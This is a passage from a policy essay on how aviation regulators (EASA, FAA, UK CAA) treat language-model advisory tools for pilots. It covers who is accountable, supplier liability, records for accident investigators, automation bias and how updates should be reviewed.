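Pilots may become less careful about following even a good verification procedure, because if the adviser is right 200 times in a row, the check will start to feel like a formality. In an emergency, the pilot in command is allowed to depart from a procedure as far as safety requires, so an order to follow the adviser could never be absolute.

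### Who answers for a bad outcome

EASA considers that AI at Levels 1 and 2 does not change who is accountable, and the human user remains accountable for the operation. The FAA wants developers to treat AI as a tool and to assign responsibility clearly. Under both approaches, a pilot who follows bad advice cannot pass responsibility to the software.

The FAA's circular also makes the airline, as the operator, responsible for ensuring that tablet applications perform as intended. This rule is reasonable for a calculator that the airline can test against the flight manual. It is harder to apply to a purchased language model, because the airline would be responsible for a product whose training data it has never seen and whose supplier may change it. Its contract with the supplier should at least guarantee a fixed version, notice of changes and help with investigations.

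For installed equipment, the company that holds the design approval is responsible for the design, and the agency can order a correction by airworthiness directive. A language-model supplier would not normally hold that approval, so its obligations would come from its contract and general liability law, which differs between countries. After an accident, a court might divide the blame among the airline, the avionics company and the model supplier in ways that cannot be predicted from the aviation rules.

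The airline's procedure would affect how blame is divided. Pilots would be hard to blame for following advice that their airline had ordered them to follow. If the airline had told them to verify the advice first, they would look at fault on paper. But if the check took two minutes and the emergency allowed only 30 seconds, the procedure would have protected the airline more than the passengers.

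Investigators will need records of the model's advice. The FAA expects its representatives and the NTSB to be able to retrieve the information stored on tablets. For a language model, useful records would include the pilot's question, the passages retrieved, the model version and the answer exactly as displayed. If the tablet shows only the latest answer and the server keeps nothing, investigators may be unable to reproduce the advice.

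In a 2025 EASA survey, aviation professionals named liability among the risks of AI, and about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the proposed uses, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*.

### Is "advisory" a sensible way in?

Supporters of an early start with advisory tools argue, with good reason, that crews can ignore a poor summary and airlines can withdraw a tablet application in a day. Experience with modest tools would also give regulators data that laboratory tests cannot. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA's 2025 proposal encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The UK CAA has also adopted principles for proportionate, risk-based regulation.

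Manufacturers add that the present situation is not safe either. Cole Crawford, a product director at Jeppesen ForeFlight, told AVBrief that every pilot has struggled through pages of notices, and that ClearNOTAMs lets them spend more time understanding the information. ClearNOTAMs keeps the original text available, as AIN's *Artificial Intelligence Powers New Jeppesen ForeFlight Features* (2026) also describes, and this is a serious safeguard.

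The opposing view is that the "advisory" label allows persuasive systems to be approved under a grade meant for replacing paper. Unlike a printed manual, a language model selects one passage and presents it confidently as the answer. The experiments on automation bias suggest that many pilots will accept that answer even when they can see contrary evidence. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and that AI systems must meet the same standards as any other aviation system. It added that labelling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding.

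The history of the tablet rules only partly supports the critics. The FAA describes tablet applications as generally replacing conventional paper products and tools, but it also accepts "natural extensions" such as near-real-time weather, and it has long allowed performance calculators. The minor grade therefore already covers software that does more than display pages. The association's demand for equal standards would not exclude the manual finder either, since regulators treat a conventional search tool of the same severity just as lightly.

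The FAA's *Safety Framework Aircraft Automation* distinguishes control automation, such as an autopilot, from information automation, which includes calculating performance or assessing the health of aircraft systems on a display or tablet. It states that approval criteria will differ with the type of task. That is a good reason to assess advice differently from control, but not to assume that advice is less dangerous, since information automation can give pilots a wrong engine diagnosis.

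The dispute matters less for the emergency assistant than it seems, because the severity of its possible failures keeps it out of the tablet category whatever its maker calls it. The critics have a stronger case against adding functions gradually. An airline might start with a viewer for notices, add summaries in an update, and later let crews ask what the notices mean for their flight. By then the application is helping to decide where the aircraft goes, yet each step may have looked minor, and the FAA leaves much of that judgement to the operator.

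Treating any update that adds generated text or lets pilots ask questions in their own words as a significant change would be a sensible compromise. The FAA could do this under its existing circular, because operators should already seek review when they are unsure. The review could be short for a tool that only quotes. The airline would have to restate the tool's intended function and the worst wrong answer it could give before crews relied on the new feature. The review would still not cover private pilots, who can use the same summaries without approval.
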